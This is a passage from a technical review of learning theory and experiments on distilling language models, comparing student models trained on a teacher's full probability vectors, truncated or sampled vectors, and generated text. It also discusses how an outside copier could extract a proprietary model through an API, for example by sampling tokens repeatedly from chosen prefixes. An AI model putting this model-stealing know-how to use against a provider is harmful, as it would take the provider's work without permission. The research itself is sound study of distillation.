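In other problems, seeing the teacher's probabilities is no substitute for choosing the prefixes. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. A teacher could write a string and then add a 1 if a secret automaton accepts it and a 0 if not. The string determines the last token, so that token's probabilities give no more information than one sample. But a student that chooses the prefixes can choose which strings to test, which is how Angluin's L\*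 algorithm (1987) learns automata efficiently. Kakade and colleagues cite L\* as strong evidence that choosing the queries gives a computational advantage over random examples.

### Sequences with a short summary

Noisy parity belongs to a much larger family, the hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states and writes one token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, call these in some sense the original language models and trace them to Claude Shannon's work in 1951. A hidden Markov model can produce noisy parity if its state records the position, the current bit and whether the number of 1s so far at the secret positions is odd. An efficient method for learning every hidden Markov model from complete texts would therefore also solve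 noisy parity.

The efficient methods that use chosen prefixes rely on a property called low rank. The rank is that of a table with one column for each prefix of a given length and one row for each possible continuation, where each cell holds the probability of that continuation after that prefix. The table is too big to write down, but if its rank is $S$, every column is a weighted sum of the same $S$ columns, and $S$ numbers capture everything about a prefix that affects what comes next. A hidden Markov model with $S$ states has rank at most $S$. Noisy parity has only two different columns at each length, one for prefixes with an even number of 1s at the secret positions and one for prefixes with an odd number.

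A student can exploit this by finding a few basis prefixes at each length whose columns generate all the others. It then adds one token to a basis prefix and writes the new column as a weighted sum of the next length's basis columns. In noisy parity, adding a 1 to an even prefix gives an odd one only if the new position is in the secret set, so these weights reveal the set. To generate text, the student carries the weights forward and updates them after each token.

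Kakade and colleagues showed that exact probabilities for chosen continuations are enough to learn any low-rank distribution over two tokens in polynomial time. Their algorithm for copiers who can only sample from chosen prefixes also needs the distribution to have high *fidelity*, which measures roughly how clearly the statistics of the continuations separate the different kinds of prefix. Noisy parity has a fidelity of at least 0.02 when the noise is 0.4, which is high enough. But the fidelity of some hidden Markov models shrinks exponentially with length, and the paper left learning those as an open problem.

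Liu and Moitra proved that sampling from chosen prefixes is enough to learn any low-rank distribution to any desired total variation distance. The number of queries and the running time are both polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and 1 over the error. Because the weights are only estimates, repeated updates can make their errors grow exponentially with the length of the text. The algorithm therefore corrects the student after every token by moving its estimate to the closest allowed distribution, as measured by KL divergence. This requires solving an optimisation problem for each token, but it stops the errors from compounding.

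This whole class therefore remains efficiently learnable from samples instead of probabilities, as long as the copier can still choose the prefixes. The number of samples required may still be impractically large. In the algorithm of Kakade and colleagues, the bound on the number of samples for a single estimate grows with the tenth power of the number of basis prefixes.

The larger problem is that real language models do not have low rank in this sense. For example, a model that reads 20 random bits and repeats them has rank over a million, because each of the $2^{20}$ possible prefixes leads to a different continuation and so no column is a combination of the others.

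### Low logit rank

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) applies the same idea to logits instead of probabilities. Its *logit matrix* has one row for each prefix and one column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the token's logit after the prefix followed by the continuation, shifted so that the logits at each position average zero. A copier can compute these shifted logits by taking the log-probabilities of all tokens and subtracting their mean. For next-token probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this gives about (1.07, −0.19, −0.88).

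A model has logit rank $d$ if every such matrix has rank at most $d$. Then $d$ numbers summarise any prefix, and the logits at every later position are a linear function of them. The model that repeats 20 bits has a logit rank of only 20, provided it gives each wrong bit a small probability, because the logits at each position depend on just one of the original bits. A model with low logit rank can still be hard to learn from complete texts, since noisy parity has a logit rank of 2.

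The same three researchers had earlier found that a wide range of modern models have approximately low logit rank. They could generate a model's response to one prompt by querying it only on unrelated prompts. In the 2025 paper they measured logit rank again on OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, using 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 continuations of 1 to 20 tokens. They compared the logit matrix with its best approximations of rank $d$, for $d$ from 5 to 500. The average error fell slowly, roughly as $d^{-0.1}$, and was about the same for much smaller samples of the matrix. This suggests that the pattern would also hold for the full matrix, which is too large to compute.

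Their main theorem is that a copier who can query the full logits at any prefix can learn any model with approximately low logit rank in polynomial time. The algorithm keeps a list of test continuations and a set of basis prefixes. It tries to predict the teacher's logits on fresh text as a linear combination of the logits at the basis prefixes. When a prediction fails, it adds the continuation that exposed the failure to the list and starts again. The process ends because, at each position, a model of rank $d$ has only about $d$ independent directions in which the algorithm's predictions can fail. A linear program keeps the combination's weights small, which serves the same purpose as Liu and Moitra's KL correction.

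This method only works if the learner can choose the prefixes, because the teacher would rarely produce them by itself. Each query joins the beginning of one text the teacher wrote to the middle of another, with an arbitrary token in between.

Golowich and colleagues describe the theorem as the first complete learning guarantee for distributions that plausibly capture modern language models, but it requires a much better approximation than they measured. Ignoring constants and other factors, the error at rank $d$ must be below about $d^{-9.5}$, while the measured error falls as about $d^{-0.1}$. At rank 100, $d^{-9.5}$ is $10^{-19}$ and $d^{-0.1}$ is 0.63. Increasing the rank makes the mismatch worse, because the requirement tightens much faster than the error falls. Halving the measured error would take about a thousand times the rank. The required accuracy also depends on the 31st power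 of the text length.

The bound on the number of queries is equally impractical, since it grows with the 13th power of the text length. For 100 tokens, that factor alone is $10^{26}$. These are upper bounds, and an actual run may need far less. A simplified version of the algorithm learned a model of rank 4,000 from a story-writing model with 8 million parameters, and the learned model produced readable but odd sentences. Golowich and colleagues list as an open problem whether the required accuracy has to depend on the rank at all.

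It is also unknown whether this guarantee holds when the copier sees only sampled tokens, not their probabilities. If the teacher's logits all lie between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, no token is extremely rare, and the copier can estimate the logits by sampling repeatedly from each prefix. But the number of samples grows as $e^{2\lambda}$, which is about 500 million for $\lambda = 10$. Without such a limit, sampling can miss differences that the algorithm needs. For example, suppose there are two possible next tokens, with logits of (40, 0) after one prefix and (40, 20) after another. Sampling from either prefix would give the first token practically every time, so no realistic number of samples would reveal the difference. But the algorithm works with weighted combinations of logits, and a weight of 1/40 turns these vectors into (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), which give the first token quite different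 probabilities of 0.73 and 0.62.

### From worst cases to real teachers

A copier who can't see the probabilities can still learn noisy parity and all low-rank distributions efficiently by sampling from chosen prefixes. Noisy parity takes 461 times as many queries without the probabilities, and no efficient method is known if the copier can't choose prefixes either. In these cases, and in the automaton example, losing prefix control hinders a copier more than losing probabilities, so it matters that some providers have withdrawn prefix control. Low logit rank, the assumption closest to real models, might be an exception, since nobody has shown that samples from chosen prefixes are enough in that case.

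An ordinary API customer also has more control than the copier who receives only complete texts, because the customer writes the prompt. If the 100 bits of noisy parity were in the prompt and the last bit were the answer, the customer could solve the problem by choosing prompts, without supplying a partly written answer. The hardness applies only to structure within the text that the teacher writes.

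Failing to learn the secret set may not matter much. A student that writes 101 random bits has learned nothing about the set, but its total variation distance from the teacher is only 0.1, because the teacher's last bit is close to a coin flip. If the noise were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the distance would be 0.4, and the student would be useless to anyone who cared about that last bit.

Even full access to a teacher's probabilities doesn't guarantee that a copier can learn efficiently. Cryptographers have designed pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones without the key, even when the tester chooses the inputs. If a teacher's last token were such a function of the preceding text, a copier that could see the full probability vector at any prefix it chose still couldn't efficiently learn to predict that token.

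Worst-case results show that no efficient learner can copy every teacher in a class, but they don't show that any particular language model is hard to copy. Real teachers learned much of their behaviour from human text, without choosing prefixes or seeing the probabilities behind it, so that part can be learned from passive samples given enough data and computation. This is weaker evidence about skills that came from later training, such as reinforcement learning, and it doesn't show that a copier could learn the same behaviour from far less data.

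## Experiments comparing full probability vectors with generated text

Neither full probability vectors nor generated text has consistently produced better students. Students trained on full vectors scored almost 7 points higher than those trained on the teacher's text in one comparison and 3.5 points lower in another. However, most of these experiments change not only the training signal but also the source of the text, how a model picks its tokens, or whether the student sees the original human answers.

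### The first translation students

Kim and Rush tested both methods on translation from English to German. Their teacher had 221 million parameters and their main student 84 million. Both were LSTMs, an older type of network than the transformers used in current language models. The training data contained 4 million sentence pairs. BLEU, the usual score for translations, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

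The students translated in two ways: with beam search and with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

| Model and training | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
| Student, human translations only | 14.7 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Student, word-level | 15.4 | 17.7 | 8.0 |
| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 | 22.7 |
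| Student, both | 18.7 | 18.9 | 10.9 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, measured here on human translations. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 8 tokens. The sequence-level student translated far better than the baseline, but the baseline typically gave the human translator's next token about 2.8 times as much probability as the student did.

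Kim and Rush's explanation is that a small student trained on beam-search text doesn't have to model every possible translation. It is trained only on the teacher's best attempt at each sentence and uses its parameters to model that translation and similar ones. The student's distribution is then peaked enough for greedy decoding to find a good translation without search. The decoding results fit this account. Sequence-level training led word-level training by 3.5 points with greedy decoding but by only 1.3 with beam search, so much of the advantage came from making search unnecessary.

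They also fine-tuned the teacher on its own translations, choosing from 35 beam-search candidates per sentence the one closest to the human translation. The teacher's BLEU score with greedy decoding rose from 17.7 to 19.6, about what it had previously reached with beam search, while its perplexity rose to 10.4. A more peaked distribution can therefore raise BLEU without a better model to learn from, although here the human translations guided the choice of text.

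On a smaller Thai-English task, with 90,000 sentence pairs and an 8-million-parameter student, the methods had similar scores. With greedy decoding, the baseline scored 10.6, word-level training 11.8, sequence-level training 12.8 and both together 13.7. With beam search, word-level training scored 13.6 and sequence-level training 13.4.

These results compare two recipes that differ in several ways. The word-level students trained on human translations, with half the weight on the ordinary loss for those translations, while the sequence-level students trained on the teacher's beam-search output. It is fairer to compare the sequence-level student with the one trained both ways, because both used the same beam-search text and only the second also received the teacher's vectors. For the 84-million-parameter student on the larger task, adding the vectors changed BLEU by 0.2 points or less and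 cut perplexity from 22.7 to 10.9. On Thai-English, it raised BLEU by 0.8 to 0.9 points and cut perplexity from 125.4 to 67.4. The drops in perplexity show that the vectors restored much of the spread that beam search had removed.

### Student size in later translation work

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Sentence-Level or Token-Level?*, asked when each method works better. They trained 16 students of various sizes on four language pairs. The table gives the word-level student's BLEU score minus the sequence-level student's, so a negative number means the teacher's text worked better.

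| Languages and teacher size | Students smaller than the teacher | Same size | Larger students |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 38M | −0.59, −0.08 | +1.25 | +1.53 |
| English to French, 52M | −2.31, −1.06 | +0.39 | +0.61 |
| English to German, 83M | −1.28 | −0.28 | +0.05, +0.10 |
| Arabic to English, 47M | −1.55, −1.50 | +1.03 | +1.04 |

Every student smaller than its teacher did better when trained on the teacher's generated text, and every larger student did better when trained on its full probability vectors, although a few of the differences are too small to be meaningful. Wei and colleagues argue that a full distribution is harder to learn than a single sentence, so training on it helps only students with enough capacity to learn it.

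In a second test, the researchers gave each small student the correct preceding words at every step, instead of letting it continue from its own output. The word-level students then scored 0.66 to 1.24 points higher than the sequence-level students on all four language pairs, although they had scored lower on three of those pairs under beam search. Small students trained on vectors were therefore better at predicting the next token from a correct prefix, but they seem to have lost that lead when they had to continue from their own mistakes.

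Noise had a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues deleted, replaced and heavily reordered words in the datasets, the word-level students lost 8% to 13% of their BLEU scores and the sequence-level students lost 3% to 9%. If the noise also affected the human translations, the sequence-level students may have lost less partly because their training replaces those translations with the teacher's.

Wei and colleagues then combined the two losses, using a learned gate to weight them. The combination scored 39.30 on German to English, against 39.15 for word-level and 39.01 for sequence-level training. By the end of training, the gate had put nearly all the weight on the word-level loss. They interpret this as the student learning the easier objective before the harder one, but a gate trained to lower the combined loss would also shift weight toward whichever loss was smaller.

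The paper's formulas leave out the prefix, so for all of these results it is unclear whether the word-level students were given prefixes from human translations or from the teacher's. If the prefixes came from human translations, the comparison has the same confound as Kim and Rush's.

The wider literature can't easily resolve this because scores from different papers are hard to combine. De Gibert and colleagues found no common evaluation practice across the translation papers they reviewed. They also describe a standard word-level recipe that mixes in the loss on human translations, as Kim and Rush's did. Their survey identifies simplified text as particularly useful for models that output all the words of a translation at once. Such a model picks each word independently of the others, so if "thank you" and "many thanks" are equally likely, it may write "many you". A teacher that always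 gives the same translation prevents this problem.

### Matched comparisons on large language models

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison on large models. Both kinds of student learn from prefixes that the teacher wrote. One trains on the token the teacher sampled at each position, and the other minimizes the forward KL to the teacher's full probability vector. The scores below are average accuracies in percent over three or four benchmarks.

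| Teacher and student | Tasks | Text only | Full vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B to 1B | General reasoning | 16.42 | 23.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | General reasoning | 52.45 | 51.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B to 1.5B | Mathematics | 52.41 | 53.46 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | Programming | 44.66 | 46.76 |

The large gap for Llama is weaker evidence for vectors than it seems. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, the student trained on text scored 22.5% and the one trained on vectors scored 33.1%. Guessing would give 25%, which suggests that the text-trained student often failed to give a usable answer. Part of the vectors' lead may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected format. In mathematics, the lead comes from two of the three benchmarks, and text was slightly ahead on the third. On one of those two, the text-trained student's score had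 a spread of 4.4 points, more than the 3-point gap.

The pattern by student size is the reverse of the one in translation. Training on vectors worked better for the three students that were much smaller than their teachers, while training on text worked better for the student closest to its teacher's size. Four pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the translation pattern doesn't always hold elsewhere. The way the text was produced may explain the difference. Beam-search text gives a small student a simpler target than the teacher's distribution, whereas sampled text gives it the same target as the vectors, with added noise.

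Training on probability vectors requires choosing a loss, and that choice can matter more than having the vectors. In the mathematics experiment, students trained on the teacher's vectors scored from 47.70 with reverse KL to 54.81 with a more flexible divergence. The student trained on text scored 52.41.

The most surprising result in the paper is that a fixed blend of the two losses beat either one alone. It scored 24.23 for the Llama student and 53.56 for Qwen2.5-3B. The blend did this while matching the teacher *less* closely on the teacher's own text. Its benefit appeared when the student wrote the text itself. Wang and colleagues measure this with *exposure bias*, the student's divergence from the teacher on prefixes the student wrote minus its divergence on prefixes the teacher wrote:

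$$\mathrm{EB} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{student}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{teacher}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid s))\big]$$

Here $s$ is a prefix, $q$ is the teacher and $p$ is the student. Adding sampled tokens to the loss reduced this quantity more than it worsened the fit on the teacher's text.

They explain this by dividing positions into *bridges*, where only one or a few tokens are acceptable, and *gardens*, where many are. An arithmetic sign in a derivation is a bridge, because a wrong sign makes the steps after it wrong. The choice between "great" and "excellent" in a conversation is a garden. A student trained on vectors leaves some probability on wrong tokens at bridges. A student trained on sampled tokens becomes more peaked, which helps at bridges but reduces variety in gardens. Consistent with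 this explanation, text-trained students had the lowest measured entropy, vector-trained students had the highest, and students trained on a blend of the two were in between.

This explanation is in tension with the equivalence of the two losses, which implies that mixing in true samples from the teacher should add only noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but note that it may not hold with finite data and a limited student. The sharpening must therefore come from something the equivalence doesn't cover, such as repeated training on the same file or text sampled at a lower temperature than the vectors. On benchmarks with one right answer, the overconfidence from memorising a file can improve scores.

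### When the vectors come with different text

Lambert and Luccioni (*Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, 2026) found almost no difference between distilling from full probability vectors and distilling from generated text. They used the fully open OLMo-2 models, with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured a student's quality as the average share of the teacher's benchmark results that it reached.

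| Student | Teacher's top-100 logits | Teacher's text | The datasets' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 7B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 13B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The study used the same hardware, prompts, optimizer and stopping rule for both methods. However, the students in the first column received only the 100 highest logits per position, and half of their loss came from ordinary training on a single correct token, so their results don't isolate the effect of training on full vectors. The generated text came from nucleus sampling, which removes the least likely tokens before each draw, so it didn't follow the teacher's full distribution either. These choices could hide a modest advantage for either method.

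The gap between the distilled students and those trained on the datasets' own answers is much larger. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, using the OLMo teacher in either form made the student worse. The datasets contain a great deal of model output, so this is not a comparison of machine text with human text. The solutions in the mathematics set, for example, come from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model than the OLMo teacher. The results in the last column therefore come partly from sequence-level distillation from better teachers.

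For someone who owns the teacher, computing logits also uses no less energy than generating text. The complete process for the 7-billion-parameter student used 28.4 kilowatt-hours with logits, 28.25 with text, and 19.5 without a teacher.

*TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) reports a more favourable result for vectors. The students were Pythia models, which have a different vocabulary from the teacher, Qwen2-7B. Li and colleagues matched each token in the teacher's vocabulary to the most similar token in the student's, judging similarity by which other tokens each one appears near. They then gave the student the teacher's vocabulary. The 1-billion-parameter student averaged 54.0% on six benchmarks after training on vectors and 49.9% after training on the teacher's answers. For the 6.9-billion-parameter student, the scores were 61.7% and 57.4%.

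Most of that difference probably comes from the training text rather than the probabilities. The vector-trained students trained on the benchmarks' own training examples and some general text, and their loss included the ordinary one. The text-trained students trained on the teacher's answers to the same questions. A third set of students trained directly on the benchmark examples, without a teacher, and scored 53.1% and 61.1% at the two model sizes. Switching from the teacher's answers to the benchmarks' own examples thus accounts for more than three-quarters of the vector-trained students' lead at both sizes, which leaves less than one point for the vectors. With five worked examples in the prompt, the vector-trained students' advantage over direct training rose to about two points.

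The choice of teacher mattered as much as the choice of method. The smaller student reached 49.9% when trained on vectors from Gemma-7B, no better than with Qwen2's text, and 55.4% when trained on vectors from Llama 3.

A full probability vector might help because it carries information about the alternatives to the recorded token, or simply because it is softer than a single token. Fang and colleagues describe earlier work that treats distillation as partly a form of adaptive label smoothing. Plain label smoothing uses no teacher and instead takes a little probability from the recorded token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* compared where in a text each technique helps. A formula for label smoothing predicts the largest benefit on easy tokens, where a model tends to be overconfident, but the measured benefit of distillation follows the opposite pattern.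 This is good evidence that the teacher's actual probabilities matter, although the study calculated where label smoothing helps instead of measuring it.

### When vectors beat ordinary training

The largest controlled study of probability vectors uses no text generated by the teacher. In the Apple study *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters from scratch on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The ordinary students learned from the token that actually came next, and the distilled ones learned only from the teacher's vector at the same position. This isolates the effect of replacing a human author's token with a model's probabilities.

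They fitted a formula that predicts a student's cross-entropy on web text, usually to within about 1%:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$L_T$ is the teacher's cross-entropy, $N_S$ is the student's parameter count, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. As the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, the last factor shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's.

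The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, and past a certain point the increase outweighs the decrease. The student of a very good teacher can then end up worse than the student of a moderately good one, an effect known as the *capacity gap*. The KL divergence between teacher and student rose with the teacher's ability in every case, so a given student copies a stronger teacher less faithfully even while still benefiting from it. In the formula, the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss.

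Training on probability vectors produced better students than ordinary training when the number of tokens was modest, but worse ones when it was large. Menon and colleagues' bound on the student's error predicts the same pattern.

If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, training the student in the ordinary way is always a better use of the same computation. Distillation is more efficient when the teacher already exists or will serve other purposes, and then only up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. A copier benefits from this because someone else has already trained the teacher.

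Querying the teacher still takes computation. Training a model on a token takes about three times the computation of running the model on it once. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, obtaining its vector for each token raises the total from 3 to 13 times the computation of running the student once. Storing the vectors and reusing them for several students spreads out the extra computation, and the same is true of generated text.

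Busbridge and colleagues' result can't be turned into a ratio between probability vectors and sampled text, because their ordinary students were trained on human-written text, which contains none of the teacher's errors. A student trained on the teacher's samples would have had the teacher's mistakes in its data in addition to the noise of single tokens, and it would have been trained on different prefixes.

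### Strong students from text alone

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 along with six students, which are the best-known case of successful distillation from text. The students have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and are built on open Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, and used neither probability vectors nor reinforcement learning to train them.

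The company reports that the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8%. A Qwen base model of the same size, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning but without R1's text, reached 47.0%. Training on R1's written reasoning therefore gave the smaller model a skill that it had not acquired through reinforcement learning alone.

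DeepSeek had full access to its teacher, R1, and could have computed its probability vectors, but these would not have matched the students' vocabularies directly. The company published no comparison with students trained on probability vectors. Its results show that text can be enough for strong mathematics scores, but vectors might have produced the same scores with fewer examples, or a student closer to R1 in other respects.

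The company also checked the reasoning examples and discarded wrong or unreadable ones, so the students trained toward R1's better answers instead of its full distribution. This tends to raise accuracy but lower fidelity to R1. The Qwen and Llama models had already learned a lot of mathematics before training on R1's text, so 800,000 examples is a poor estimate of how many it would take to teach the skill from nothing. Reasoning text also suits training on sampled text because so many of its tokens are nearly certain.

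The quality of the teacher affects how well a student learns from its text. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) collected answers to the same prompts from three teachers and fine-tuned students on each teacher's answers. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, the strongest teacher, produced the best students, and QwQ-32B produced the weakest. The results showed no sign of a capacity gap among these teachers. The experiment held the prompts constant but not the number of tokens, so a teacher that wrote longer reasoning would also have given its student more text to learn from.

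## Experiments with truncated and sampled probability vectors

Many developers who could use the teacher's whole probability vector keep only part of it, because full vectors take too much space to store. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing them for a trillion tokens of text with Llama 3's vocabulary would take 128 petabytes, even at one byte per probability. People outside the laboratory usually can't get the full vector, because APIs that return probabilities typically do so for at most the 20 most likely tokens.

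When k is small, keeping only the top k entries of each probability vector can produce a worse student than training with no teacher. A random selection of about the same number of entries works almost as well as the full vector.

### How truncation biases the student

Let $K$ be the set of kept tokens and $M$ their total probability under the teacher. The simplest top-k loss leaves all other tokens out of the sum:

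$$L = \sum_{v\in K} q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

For a single sampled token $y$, the gradient was $p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$. Weighting this by $q(y)$ and adding it up over the kept tokens gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} M\,p(v) - q(v) & \text{if } v \in K\\ M\,p(v) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the full vector, the gradient for each token's logit would be $p(v) - q(v)$. With the truncated vector, the gradient for a dropped token stays positive until its probability reaches zero, so each training step lowers that token's logit. The lost probability moves to the kept tokens, and training settles at $p(v) = q(v)/M$ for them, where $M$ is the teacher's total probability on the kept tokens. At the toy prefix with k = 2, $M$ is 0.9, and the student learns (0.78, 0.22, 0) from the teacher's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

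The other two ways of handling the missing probability avoid this error. One rescales both models' top-k probabilities, and the other adds one extra category for all other tokens. The table shows how each loss affects a student that already matches the teacher exactly.

| Loss with k = 2 | Push on A, B, C for a perfect copy | Where training settles |
|---|---|---|
| Other tokens left out | +0.07, +0.02, −0.09 | (0.78, 0.22, 0) |
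| Both vectors rescaled | 0, 0, 0 | any student with A and B in the ratio 7 to 2 |
| Extra category | 0, 0, 0 | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |

The extra category looks perfect here only because it contains a single token. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, derive a formula for the general case. It splits the full divergence into three parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = M\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_K\,\|\,p_K) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M\,\|\,P) \;+\; (1-M)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\text{rest}}\,\|\,p_{\text{rest}})$$

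The first part compares the ratios among the kept tokens. The second compares the total probability that the teacher gives those tokens, $M$, with the student's total, $P$. The third compares how the two models divide the remaining probability, the tail, among the other tokens. Rescaling both vectors keeps only the first part, and the extra category keeps the first two. A top-k list has no information about the third part, but that part's weight is only $1-M$. If the kept tokens hold 98% of the teacher's probability and the divergence within the tail is 1, the third part adds 0.02.

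### The cost in pretraining

To measure the harm from truncation, Anshumann and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter students from scratch on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. They also tried three ways to correct for the missing probability. The first used the extra category, which they call a "ghost token". The second gave all the missing probability to the token that came next in the text, and the third spread it evenly over the vocabulary.

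The table gives each student's cross-entropy on web text and its calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

| Training signal | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Next token of the text, no teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 12, others left out | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 25, others left out | 2.82 | 3.2% |
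| Top 50, others left out | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 100, others left out | 2.77 | 1.1% |
| Top 300, others left out | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Top 50 plus ghost token | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| Top 20, remainder to the true next token | 2.76 | 2.3% |
| Top 100, remainder to the true next token | 2.75 | 1.2% |
| Full vector | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Students trained on vectors truncated to 25 tokens or fewer did worse than students trained without a teacher. As expected from the gradient, they were overconfident in the top tokens. They also did badly when the next word was one the teacher had ranked low, because they had learned to give such words almost no probability.

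The ghost token recovered 59% of the gap between ordinary training and training on full vectors, while the plain top-50 loss recovered 5%. Giving the remaining probability to the true next token recovered 73% with only 20 tokens and 97% with 100. Spreading it evenly fixed the calibration but raised the loss to 2.85, because real tail probabilities are far from equal.

The repair that uses the true next token still has some bias. If the text's next token followed the teacher's probabilities, the average target at the toy prefix would be (0.77, 0.22, 0.01), which gives C a tenth of the probability the teacher gives it. The repair's advantage is that rare tokens can appear in the target. An API customer with a top-20 list could use this repair or the ghost token, because both need only the list and the next token.

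All these percentages refer to a small gap in loss, from 2.81 (a perplexity of 16.6) to 2.75 (a perplexity of 15.6). Anshumann and colleagues report the full-vector loss as 2.75 in one comparison and 2.74 in another, a difference equal to a sixth of the gap, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Sampling from the vector

Anshumann and colleagues recommend drawing tokens at random from the teacher's vector at each position, with replacement, and using the observed frequencies as the target, instead of keeping a fixed list of tokens. A token that comes up 35 times in 50 draws gets a target of 0.7. Their 50 draws per position contained only about 12 distinct tokens, because likely tokens come up repeatedly. Each distinct token takes three bytes to store, so a trillion positions would need about 36 terabytes instead of 128 petabytes.

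A student trained on sampled tokens had a loss of 2.75, the same as one trained on full probability vectors, while a student trained on only the top 12 tokens had a loss of 2.87. Even with an average of 2.4 distinct sampled tokens per position, the loss was 2.77.

The errors from sampling average to zero over many positions, while truncation makes the same error everywhere. This explains the result, which is surprising if one looks at a single position. There, no other choice of 12 tokens, rescaled to add up to 1, comes closer to the teacher's vector than the top 12, and 50 draws give a poor estimate of a rare token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.001 appears in about 5% of sets of 50 draws, and then usually gets a target of 0.02, which is twenty times too high.

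Anshumann and colleagues checked this on one large batch by measuring the angle between each method's gradient and the gradient from full vectors. At 0° the two gradients point the same way, and at 90° they are unrelated.

| Target | Angle to the full gradient | Relative length |
|---|---|---|
| Top 12 | 58° | 2.4 |
| Top 50 | 48° | 1.8 |
| Top 300 | 30° | 1.3 |
| 12 distinct sampled tokens | 4° | 1.0 |

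The model in this test had already trained on full vectors, so its remaining gradient was probably small. That would make a consistent error look especially large. Even so, 12 sampled tokens came much closer than the top 300.

These results are also relevant to distillation from text, because each draw is an ordinary next-token sample. A copier with prefix control could get the same target without seeing any probabilities by requesting one token 50 times at every position, or 50,000 requests for a 1,000-token text. Estimating the gradient accurately at a single prefix takes thousands of draws according to the earlier formulas, but training needs only an accurate average over a batch, and 50 draws per position were enough for that.

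The experiment did not include training on text generated by the teacher in the usual way, which supplies one sampled token per prefix. The student without a teacher learned from web text, so the gap of 0.06 compares a model's probabilities with human authors' words and does not measure what full vectors add to text sampled from the teacher. All the students also trained on prefixes from web text, which a teacher generating its own text would rarely produce.

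Even the advantage over web text may not last. When Anshumann and colleagues trained the 300-million-parameter student on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, it reached a loss of 2.48 with ordinary training, sampled targets and full vectors alike. But the two distilled students kept a 1.2-point lead on benchmarks.

The teacher's fit to the text also matters. With Llama-3-8B as the teacher, distillation lowered a small student's loss from 2.99 to 2.98. When the researchers first trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of the same kind of text, distillation lowered the loss to 2.96. Someone copying a teacher through an API can't retrain it, so probability vectors for text from other sources may be less useful to them than to the teacher's owner.

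Saved vectors are also exact only for the prefix that produced them. In one test, the same document followed different, unrelated documents in the teacher's input and the student's. The saved vectors gave 79% to 90% of the improvement from running the teacher live, depending on how much text the teacher processed at once. With identical prefixes, they gave 96%. Someone copying a model through an API faces a similar mismatch if the provider adds hidden instructions or reasoning to the prefix.

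### A larger student and a less noisy sample

The same comparison with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 3-billion-parameter student and 100 billion tokens shows more clearly what truncation damages. The acceptance rate in the table comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. It directly measures how well the student predicts its teacher's output.

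| Training signal | Loss | Calibration error | Acceptance rate | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.37 | 0.3% | 71.1% | 55.6 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 4.7% | 73.0% | 56.6 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 1.8% | 73.1% | 57.1 |
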